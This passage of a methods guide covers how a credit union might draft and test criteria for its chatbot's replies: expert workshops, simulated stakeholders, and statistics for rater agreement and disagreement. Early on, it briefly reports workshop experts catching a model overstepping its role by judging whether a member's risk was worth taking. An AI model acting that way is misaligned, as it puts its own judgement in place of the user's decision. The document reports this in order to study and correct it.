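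Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad in response, and the same experts commented on three prototypes. Participants write in a shared document, and the system inserts the text into the instructions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each person has a private panel of example conversations, where they can rerun the model's answer under the current draft or continue the conversation. Participants can also bring an example into the shared document and rewrite the model's answer together. Another language model then proposes a rule that would produce an answer closer to the rewritten one.

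The second study tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the first study. The experts worked in eight groups of two to four people from the same field. In a 90-minute session, each group wrote rules on conversational tone and rules on hard limits, with 25 minutes for each. They used PolicyPad for one task and a simpler system for the other. The simpler system had the shared document and a model that followed the draft, but no built-in example conversations and no checklist of what makes a good rule.

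Feng and colleagues judged 40 of the rules the groups wrote with PolicyPad to be new (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the simpler system (18.2%). A rule counted as new if it added something to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles and to those from earlier workshops with lawyers. Language models made the first selection, and two of the researchers made the final decision. Experts from other groups rated both sets of rules about equally on whether the rules covered important considerations and whether the experts agreed with them.

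This comparison doesn't show how much it helps to see the model act on a draft, since participants could do that in both versions. The evidence for that comes from what the researchers saw in the workshops. Experts caught the model overstepping, for example by judging whether a risk was worth taking, then changed the draft and watched the answers change. Some of what they wrote would be useful at the credit union. One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what a person can do, but to refer people to a lawyer when they ask what they should do. Under that rule, the reply about the consolidation loan, which lists the costs and names a debt adviser, would be close to ideal.

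The groups accepted every rule that the system proposed after they had edited an answer. One participant explained that even imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas for other rules. Accepting every suggestion does no harm in a first draft, but if nobody goes back to the text, the language model's phrasing becomes the criterion.

At the credit union, the organisers would put the draft criteria into the model's instructions and give it the same requests again. If the draft says "states every cost of the loan", the model might list every fee in a message that few members would finish, and the people who wrote the criterion would see that it rewards something they don't want. Where two readings remain, the organisers can run the model under each and show the answers side by side. Since the credit union holds the weights, it can use the same version of the model in every session.

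These trial answers should not count towards the test score, because the test has to show how the model behaves with the instructions it will have once deployed. The organisers should also hold back some cases from discussion, because people who have spent an hour on one reply may write criteria that fit that reply and little else.

### Agreement that comes too quickly

The experts in both PolicyPad studies agreed easily. In the first, they quickly resolved their disagreements and wrote rules with broad support. In the second, they rarely challenged one another. Feng and colleagues think they may have been being polite to new collaborators. Shared training is another possible reason.

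The experts nevertheless disagreed about some basic questions:

- Mental health experts differed on whether the model should act like a therapist. Some concluded that it could do so as a stopgap for people waiting for professional help.
- They also differed on tone. Some wanted generic replies until the model had properly assessed the user, and others wanted it to show more empathy the more distress the user expressed.
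- Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for the model to suggest action items, meaning legal steps the user could take. Others didn't mind, because the professional rules that bind lawyers don't bind an AI system.
- Lawyers broadly agreed that the model should not act like a lawyer, and considered empathetic replies undesirable. Mental health experts thought empathy essential.

In earlier workshops, legal experts had all agreed that AI should not recommend legal action. A researcher who had seen only those workshops would have thought the question was settled. Feng and colleagues expect that further rounds would resolve some of the disagreements if the scenarios were written to target them, but they had no time to try.

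A criterion can also be as ambiguous as the value statement it was supposed to replace. Everyone at the credit union might accept "gives the member a fair picture of the loan", though the lawyer thinks it requires a complete list of costs and the ethics officer thinks it requires a warning. Nobody notices the difference until two raters label the first loan reply differently. By then the workshop is over, and the disagreement looks like careless rating.

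A tired group may settle on a literal criterion that everybody can apply, such as "lists all fees", and leave out whether the member got an honest answer.

The held-back cases can reveal both problems. Some days after the drafting session, each participant privately judges, as in PolicyCraft, whether the answer in each case passes under the draft criteria as written and whether it should pass. If people split on the first question, they had not agreed on what the criteria mean. If most say that an answer passes but shouldn't, the criteria have left out something they care about.

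### Language models in place of absent people

Some people are hard to recruit for a workshop. Members in arrears, for example, may have little spare time and may not want to discuss their debts with the lender. Organisers may be tempted to have a language model play them, since it can produce disagreement on request.

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, did this for three uses of AI. They had GPT-4o name the stakeholders in each, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for a medical diagnosis assistant. They wrote a description of the system for each stakeholder, for example "surgeons using" the assistant, and reworded it in six ways. A tool based on language models then picked the risks that applied from a catalogue. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if it came up under every rewording that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict when any two stakeholders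 differed on a risk. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for autonomous vehicles and 10 of 47 for medical diagnosis.

Yadav and colleagues did not check these results with real surgeons or patients, and they acknowledge that simulated stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations. Some of the conflicts may also come from the method. If the tool identifies a risk for surgeons under all six rewordings and for patients under five, this counts as a conflict, although the two results hardly differ.

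Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six models play Korean citizens and compared their answers with national surveys. With GPT-6-sol as the main model, they asked 640 simulated citizens eight policy questions. The answers differed from those of the matching survey groups by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one survey group favoured a position more than another group did, the simulation matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

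The simulated citizens were also too much alike. Two of them with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents. Ten simulated members in arrears might therefore express little more than one opinion.

Simulated discussion did no better. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from real respondents' records. Of the real panellists who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59.2% at the end. The simulated groups started with 29% to 89% in favour, depending on the model, and with all six models they ended with a majority for stopping. Results were similar when the simulated participants could not see one another's arguments, so a lifelike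 debate between them is weak evidence of how a real discussion would change minds.

Suggesting arguments is a more modest task. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared models' comments on 558 sets of proposed US federal regulations with the public's. GPT-5 by itself made 37.8% of the points that people had made. When it wrote as seven different kinds of stakeholder, it made 60.4% of them, though mostly because it wrote much more. Only about a fifth of its points matched anything a person had said. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, opposed proposals outright in 5.1% of its points and argued from experience in 0.8%. The figures for people were 30.4% and 5.8%.

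Newer models may do better on this test, but the credit union needs members to supply exactly what was missing. A model can suggest that a borrower might find "I cannot advise you" unhelpful, but it is less likely to mention that the borrower's last two lenders wrote the same words before they stopped answering.

The wider evidence on simulated people is mixed but mostly unfavourable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users were too cooperative and simulated customers differed less between groups than real ones do, but also one that found similar trends in people and in models built to imitate those same people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that simulated averages can resemble human ones even when the variation and patterns within subgroups do not.

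*Justice After Identity* (2026) raises an objection that applies even to an accurate simulation. People have political standing as well as opinions, and they must be able to correct how others represent them. A simulated member cannot complain of being misrepresented. The credit union could reasonably ask a model for objections and extra cases before the workshop, but it should not enter the model's verdicts in the grid as though they came from members.

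### An agenda for the credit union

The invented credit union could recruit ten staff and ten members. Two staff would come from each of legal, compliance, ethics, product and the branches, and at least half the members would have been behind on a loan. The credit union should pay the members, since the staff attend on paid time. The organisers collect 20 cases, including some from every group, and hold eight back.

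| Session | Who meets | What they do | What the organisers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judging (60 minutes) | Staff and members separately | Each person judges 12 cases alone and writes a reason for each verdict | The grid of verdicts and reasons |
| 2. Reasons (90 minutes) | Five tables, each with two staff from different groups and two members | Discuss the four most divided cases. Everyone reads out a reason before open discussion, members first, and then votes again in private | Reasons for and against each answer, and any changed verdicts |
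| 3. Drafting (90 minutes) | The same tables | Draft criteria, run the model under them and revise. Where a table has two readings, run both | Every version of the draft, with the answers it produced |
| 4. Check (45 minutes, a week later) | Nobody; each person works alone | Rate the eight held-back cases under a combined draft, and record whether each answer should pass | The final draft and the cases that still divide people |

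The organisers combine the five tables' drafts between the last two sessions. Where the drafts conflict, the organisers should keep both versions rather than look for wording that covers both. The sessions take 95 hours of participants' time in total, which is a lot for a small lender. If that is too much, discussing fewer cases would be better than leaving out the private judging or the final check.

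The reply about the consolidation loan would probably be among the four cases in the second session. Suppose the tellers ask for a kind sentence at the start and nobody objects. A member then says the monthly figure had been misleading, so compliance staff add the total cost over the life of the loan. In the third session, participants at each table run the model under two drafts. Under one, it gives the costs and the name of a debt adviser, and under the other it also says that the loan would probably leave the member worse off. A week later, 11 of the 20 participants think an answer without that warning should pass and nine think it should fail, with staff and members on both sides. The organisers record this as a disputed case and attach both drafts, both answers and the reasons.

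## Measuring disagreement within and between staff groups

After the workshop, the invented credit union has a grid of private verdicts from 20 people. The organisers want to know how much the participants disagree and whether they divide by role. If the lawyers all read "straight" one way and the tellers all read it another, the credit union has two readings to choose between. If the lawyers disagree with one another as much as they do with the tellers, the lawyers have no shared reading to consider. The usual statistics measure only the total disagreement, so the organisers need further steps to find out how much of it is within roles and how much is between them.

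### Four statistics

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of pairs of raters who give a case the same verdict. If p of n raters pass an answer and f fail it, the share of pairs who disagree is 2pf / (n(n − 1)). With three passes and three fails this is 18/30, or 60%, so agreement is 40%.

Percent agreement can be high simply because nearly every answer passes. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers and each fails four, but never the same four. They agree on 92% of the answers, though neither confirmed a single failure that the other found. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with what would be expected if each rater had given out the same number of passes and fails at random:

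kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement here is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.923. This is slightly above the observed 0.92, so kappa is −0.04. If each rater had failed 50 answers and the two had still agreed on 92, expected agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead, and with any number of raters:

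alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of labels for the same case that differ. Expected disagreement is the same share calculated over pairs drawn from all the labels in the test, regardless of case. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that labels for the same case agree no more than randomly paired labels would. On a scale from 1 to 5, alpha can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

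The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of variance that comes from differences between cases. The rest comes from the raters. Some versions ignore consistent differences in harshness, such as one rater always scoring two points lower than the others. A test with a pass mark needs the "absolute agreement" version, which counts these differences as error, because a harsh rater fails answers that others would pass.

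Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches statistics to designs as follows. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two raters label every case pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters per case, always the same number, pass or fail | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more raters per case, scores from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha with distances |
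| Some labels missing, or the number of raters varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| The same two raters give every case a continuous score | Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement |

The credit union should use alpha, since some of its 20 participants will probably skip a case.

Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it can be low even when raters agree on most items. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' answers, and on one criterion they were unanimous for 93% of the answers, but alpha was only 0.15. Almost all the scores were the same, so a few disagreements over the rare ones lowered alpha. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts agreed on 92% of multiple-choice questions, with an alpha of 0.34. Agreement between two of three raters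 is also an easy standard to meet, and it is always met when the only choices are pass and fail. The credit union should therefore publish percent agreement and alpha together, with the share of labels that were passes.

Krippendorff treats an alpha of 0.80 as the level for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban proposes requiring 0.80 whenever a score decides whether a system is deployed. These thresholds make sense if disagreement is error, but when people dispute a value, a low alpha may accurately describe their views. The credit union could raise its alpha just by replacing "gives a straight answer" with "lists every fee".

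### How evaluation papers report agreement

Few published evaluations offer a good model to copy. In the same work, from August 2026, Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps:

- 26 papers (47%) reported no statistic for agreement between raters.
- 11 used a statistic that did not fit their design, for example by treating a five-point scale as five unrelated categories.
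- 5 gave percent agreement only.
- 2 used a suitable statistic but did not explain how to interpret the value.
- 11 used a suitable statistic and explained it.

By this count, 80% of the 55 papers misused or omitted the statistics. Caban chose papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the papers had no ratings of their own, and leaving them out lowers the figure to 78%.

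Caban checked the coding by having three language models code the same papers. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.549 on whether the paper had used its statistics properly. Their estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The count of 26 is therefore much more reliable than the 80%. The credit union can expect a similar gap in agreement between "states the total cost", which a rater can check in the reply, and "is straight with the member", which takes judgement.

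### Two disputes with the same total

Even a suitable, properly reported statistic can fail to show whether raters' roles explain their disagreement. Suppose three legal and three frontline raters judge the reply about the consolidation loan. In pattern A, all the legal raters pass it and all the frontline raters fail it. In pattern B, two of the three legal raters pass it and two of the three frontline raters fail it.

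| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal verdicts | 3 pass, 0 fail | 2 pass, 1 fail |
| Frontline verdicts | 0 pass, 3 fail | 1 pass, 2 fail |
| Agreement among all 15 pairs | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Agreement among the 6 pairs within a group | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Agreement among the 9 pairs across groups | 0 of 9 (0%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

Alpha does not distinguish the patterns either. In ten cases that all follow pattern A, observed disagreement is 0.60. The 60 labels include 30 passes and 30 fails, so expected disagreement is 2 × 30 × 30 / (60 × 59), or 0.508, and alpha is 1 − 0.60/0.508, or about −0.18. Ten cases of pattern B have the same number of passes and fails and the same observed disagreement, so alpha is again about −0.18.

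Under pattern A, the credit union has two coherent readings, and choosing either will disappoint one department. Under pattern B, sending the question to legal would not settle it, because the legal staff would disagree among themselves.

The workshop ended with a disputed case in which 11 participants would pass the answer and nine would fail it. If the ten staff split six to four and the ten members five to five, the share of pairs who agree is 47% among staff, 44% among members and 50% between the two groups, so knowing who is a member barely helps the organisers predict a verdict. If all ten staff had passed the answer and nine of the ten members had failed it, the total would still be 11 to nine, but agreement would be 100% among staff, 80% among members and 10% between the groups.

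### Comparing a group with everyone else

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this comparison into a published method. For each group of raters they calculate in-group cohesion, which is agreement among its members, and cross-group cohesion, which is agreement between its members and everyone else. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

group association index = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

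If in-group cohesion is divided by cross-group cohesion, a value of 1 means people agree with their own group about as much as with outsiders. A higher value suggests a shared reading. In the main results, in-group cohesion is Krippendorff's alpha within the group, and cross-group cohesion is a similar statistic that pairs each member only with outsiders.

The index cannot be calculated for ten cases of pattern A alone. If the lawyers pass everything, expected disagreement among them is zero, so calculating alpha would mean dividing by zero. The test also needs cases where everyone agrees on the verdict. Adding five answers that everyone passes and five that everyone fails gives an overall alpha of about 0.4 under either pattern. With pattern A, in-group alpha for legal is 1, cross-group cohesion is 0.2 and the index is 5. With pattern B, in-group alpha is 0.33, cross-group cohesion is 0.46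 and the index is 0.7.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to two sets of ratings. In the first, 104 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but some combinations of race and gender did:

| Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
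| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men were cohesive largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". An index below 1, as for Asian women, suggests that the group label combines people with different views. In-group alpha was low even in the most cohesive groups, so one Latine woman's verdict did not reliably predict another's. Measures that depend less on the balance of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings gave much higher agreement.

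In the second set, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 social media comments for offensiveness. Raters over 50 from the region the paper calls the Sinosphere had the highest index, 2.2. Their in-group alpha was only 0.137, but the index was high because cross-group cohesion, which alpha is divided by, was even lower, at 0.061. The credit union should therefore report both values as well as the index.

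Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether a high index could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels among the raters many times, keeping each rater's verdicts intact, and counting how often the shuffled groups score as high as the real ones. Six raters can be divided into three "legal" and three "frontline" in 20 ways. Under pattern A, two of these produce a perfect division: the real one and the one with the two labels swapped. A perfect division would therefore come up 10% of the time if role had no bearing on the verdicts, and having the raters judge more cases would not lower that figure. With four raters in each group, it would be 2 in 70, or about 3%.

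These groups are demographic, and it is not yet known whether the method works as well for staff roles. Some evidence suggests that cohesion varies with expertise. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which concerns emotional support from AI, experts agreed closely on how far answers soothed the user (kappa 0.80) and reframed the problem (0.69). For pairs of lay raters, the intraclass correlations were 0.27 and 0.26. The statistics and samples differ, so the gap is only approximate. But if the credit union's members agree as little as the lay raters did, their average score would not represent a reading that members share.

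### Splitting the variance

Comparing pairs of raters works well for two or three groups. For a larger grid, the organisers can fit a statistical model, usually a mixed-effects model, that divides the variation in labels among several sources:

- Case: some answers are better than others, and everyone can see it.
- Group: one department is stricter than another on everything.
- Individual rater: one person is stricter than colleagues in the same role.
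- Case by group: departments differ about particular kinds of case.
- Remainder: everything else, including one-off reactions and slips.

Staff group accounts for all the variation in the ten cases of pattern A and one ninth of it in pattern B. The rest of the variation in pattern B is attributed to an individual lawyer if the same one dissents every time, or to the remainder if a different lawyer dissents each time.

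The case-by-group component matters most for a disputed value. Suppose half the cases are replies about loans and half are replies to complaints. Legal passes every loan reply and fails every complaint reply, while frontline does the reverse. Both departments pass half the cases, so the group component is zero even though they disagree about every case. A group component without a case-by-group component may mean only that one department marks more strictly.

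This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains it for language models that act as raters, and distinguishes components of variation that shift every score from those that change the order of the answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, add variation within one person, such as a rater who gives a different label when tired. If each person judges each case only once, the organisers cannot tell such lapses from considered views. To separate them, they could repeat a few cases with everyone some weeks later.

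*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in these judgements and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% attributed to neither. Seven physicians had unusual marking habits, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

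The 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement, because the model had no separate term for the case. The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and 77% of the labels were passes, so randomly paired labels would disagree about 35% of the time. This gives an alpha of about 0.38, meaning that roughly 60% of the variation was disagreement about the same answer. All the raters were physicians, so members of a single profession can disagree a good deal even when none of them is much stricter than the others.

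### More cases or more raters

The organisers can afford only a limited number of ratings, so they could have many people judge a few cases or a few people judge many. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this choice in a series of papers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), one of the series, found that even five to ten ratings per case were too few for many common measures.

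Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, then looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget of ratings. They fitted a simulator to real sets of human labels and generated labels from two imaginary models. Model A drew its labels from the same distribution as the people, while model B's distribution was partly noise. A good test should detect that A is closer to the human labels. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per case.

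The best way to divide the budget between cases and raters per case depended on the measure. One measure, accuracy, compares the model's most common label with people's. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of labels, so it distinguishes a three-to-two split from a unanimous vote. The table gives the smallest budget sufficient to detect the difference when model B's distribution was 30% noise, and the number of raters per case that worked best at that budget.

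| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per case | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters per case |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater per case | 500 ratings, 80 raters per case |
| Offensiveness of posts, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters per case | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters per case |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that testers often need more than ten raters per case, rather than the usual one, three or five. This holds mainly when the testers care about the spread of opinion. For matching a majority vote, one or two raters and more cases usually worked better. The credit union cares about the spread, so having 20 participants rate 12 cases is a sensible choice, though their 240 ratings are well short of 1,000.

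Other research favours more cases over more ratings per case. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that more cases can be better when the budget is large, under certain assumptions about comparing two options. These findings are compatible with Google's, because a ranking requires only a stable average.

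The Google papers report simulations, and Pandita and colleagues did not check their results on newly collected ratings. Their simulated models also labelled content, as people do. The findings therefore apply most directly to choosing an LLM judge that reproduces the range of human verdicts, and less directly to scoring a chatbot's replies.

The early simulations treated every rating as coming from a different person. In practice the same people judge many cases, and their habits affect all their ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked who gave each rating and found that reliable comparisons needed more ratings in total and often more raters. When they modelled toxicity raters as working in batches, as the real raters had, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The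 credit union has the same few people judging everything, so these higher figures are the better guide.

### What two lawyers can show

Many firms have only two lawyers. A single case then gives only one comparison, so agreement within legal is either 0% or 100%. Thirty cases give 30 comparisons, and an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

If these two are the whole legal department, the firm can state accurately which answers both its lawyers passed, which both failed and which they disagreed on. But it cannot tell how much of their agreement comes from being lawyers. They may agree because they are both cautious and have worked together for ten years, and their successors might read "straight" differently.

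More cases will not solve this problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why with 350,000 judgements by LLM judges. Suppose a firm uses scores to compare several chatbots, and each judge has a slight preference for certain ones. Adding cases averages out the luck of which cases were chosen, but the preferences remain. With unlimited cases, reliability can only approach this ceiling:

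ceiling = variance between chatbots / (variance between chatbots + variance from judges' preferences / number of judges)

On MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, the ceiling for one judge was 0.60 in a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak judge. The same formula gives a ceiling of 0.75 for two judges. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for one was 0.80. Human experts were less self-consistent than LLM judges in a matched comparison, so two lawyers may well do worse.

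Two raters can be enough for some tasks. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human raters scoring two writing tasks reached a reliability of 0.81. For ratings of drawings' creativity, *PainterBench* (2026) gives a reliability of 0.39 for one rater and 0.84 for the average of eight. The standard formula behind that calculation gives 0.56 for two. When values are disputed, however, averaging can produce a stable score that matches nobody's view. Under pattern A, enough raters from both departments would give a very stable pass rate of 50%.

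The firm can learn more from its two lawyers by comparing them with more people. If it compares them with two tellers, then even if the members of each pair agree with each other, random shuffling would produce an equally clear split at least one time in three. If it compares them with the 18 other people in the workshop, there are 190 possible pairs, so the chance that the lawyers would be the most distinctive pair by luck is 1 in 190. If they were the most distinctive pair, that would be good evidence that they see things differently from everyone else, but not that their profession is the reason.

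Anand also found that asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, raised the ceiling for a single judge to 0.986. But the judges favoured the first answer by 8.6 percentage points, so the firm should show each pair in both orders. Two lawyers could use this method to choose between two versions of the chatbot, but the firm could not use it to decide whether either version is good enough to pass.

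Lawyers from other credit unions could judge the same cases. If they agree with the two in-house lawyers, lawyers in general probably share that reading. If they split, the report to the board should say "both our lawyers passed this answer", not "legal passed it".

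## Telling rater error, unclear wording and conflicting values apart

The credit union can use agreement statistics to see who disagrees with whom, but not why. Suppose its two lawyers give opposite verdicts on a reply. One of them may have skipped a sentence. The two may understand "a fair picture of the loan" differently. Or one may think the credit union owes members its honest opinion, while the other thinks it owes them only the facts. The credit union would waste its time if it redrafted the criterion because a lawyer had skipped a sentence, or retrained a lawyer who had read every word but disagreed about what it owes members.

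### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, write about raters who decide whether AI answers are safe. They distinguish three sources of disagreement and propose a remedy for each:

- Operational failure: a rater misunderstands the task or makes a mistake in carrying it out. For example, the instructions ask about the model's answer, but the rater judges the user's message as well. The remedy is better training and quality control.
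- Policy ambiguity: the wording leaves room for interpretation. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't tell raters whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks it. The remedy is clearer wording.
- Value pluralism: raters hold different views of what is harmful, shaped by their culture, identity and values. The remedy is deliberation about how to accommodate those views.

Most safety datasets settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which treats rater error, unclear wording and conflicting values alike. If most raters misread the instructions in the same way, their mistake becomes the official label, and if only a minority sees a harm, the label doesn't reflect their view.

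Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and values is often blurry. Their example is a rule that AI answers should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who clarifies it must decide whose understanding of those values takes precedence. The credit union would face the same choice if it clarified "a fair picture of the loan", because it would have to decide whether to require a warning. If the organisers ask a drafter only to tidy the wording, the drafter could therefore settle a conflict of values without anyone noticing.

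The scheme also has no category for differences in knowledge, like those between the debt specialist and the member. When one person knows something about loans that another doesn't, the remedy is to share the fact.

### Reconstructing a rater's rules

The obvious way to find out why raters disagree is to ask them. But written explanations take time, and Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. They propose working out each rater's rules from the labels alone, using what they call an annotator policy model. They build one as follows:

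1. GPT-4o goes through BeaverTails, a public set of chatbot exchanges, and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety.
2. The researchers remove near-duplicates and merge related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
3. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. A mark records only that a weapon comes up, for example, and leaves open whether mentioning it is harmful.
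4. For each rater, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. In one version, each concept adds some weight towards "unsafe". The other version is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if these two concepts appear together". Both versions predict "safe" unless something counts against the text.
5. To compare two raters, the researchers list the concepts or rules that appear in one rater's model but not in the other's.

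They first tried this on language models acting as raters. They told one, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe and another, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe, and the comparison recovered the difference. They then modelled five language-model raters that had no such instructions. The simple models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels on BeaverTails exchanges about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 80% on a second dataset. The paper's summary reports an accuracy of over 80%, but that holds for only three of the five raters, and only on the first dataset. The rule lists caught 47% to 78% of the answers that the raters had called unsafe.

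The human ratings came from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. Many of the users in them were trying to provoke the chatbot, but the raters' task was to judge only its response. Oesterling and colleagues drew up a new list of concepts that included the chatbot's behaviour, such as asking a follow-up question. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, and found three patterns:

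- Some people called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot responded safely. The researchers class this as operational failure.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The researchers class this as ambiguity, because the policy doesn't settle whether a change of subject is good enough.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The researchers class this as ambiguity too.

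The researchers also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. The researchers take such differences as evidence of value pluralism.

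The labels alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from rater error, unclear wording or conflicting values. The dispute over changing the subject counts as ambiguity when individuals differ from the experts, but as a difference in values when one generation differs from another. The disagreement about tea could come from what people know about coughs or from what they think counts as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why, so someone still has to talk to the raters to find out.

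The credit union cannot use the method anyway, because 12 verdicts per person are far too few to fit a model. But it can borrow one of the paper's checks, which was to edit a text so that the model's predicted label changed and see whether the rater's label changed too. If a member fails a reply and explains that it was cold, the organisers can add a kind sentence and ask again. If the member still fails it, coldness wasn't the whole reason.

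### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that three certified psychiatrists disagreed widely even though they used the same rubric and had trained together. The researchers wrote 90 messages of the kind people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. Four language models answered each message, giving 360 answers. The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

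| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

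Every factor had an intraclass correlation below 0.40, which is poor by the guideline the researchers use. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the values to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still fair at best.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although the figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

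In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different way of judging:

- Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. A's scores were the highest overall, with an average of 4.19.
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B saw a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the person close the chat. B's average was 3.76.
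- Expert C stressed cultural context, and that a chatbot knows nothing about how isolated its user is or whom they could turn to. C's average was 3.64.

These outlooks help explain the low agreement on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 to which A gave a 4, and carelessness would not produce such a regular pattern.

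Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a consistent difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, even if all three rank the answers in the same order. The intraclass correlation for this factor is slightly above zero, which suggests that they agreed weakly about which answers were better.

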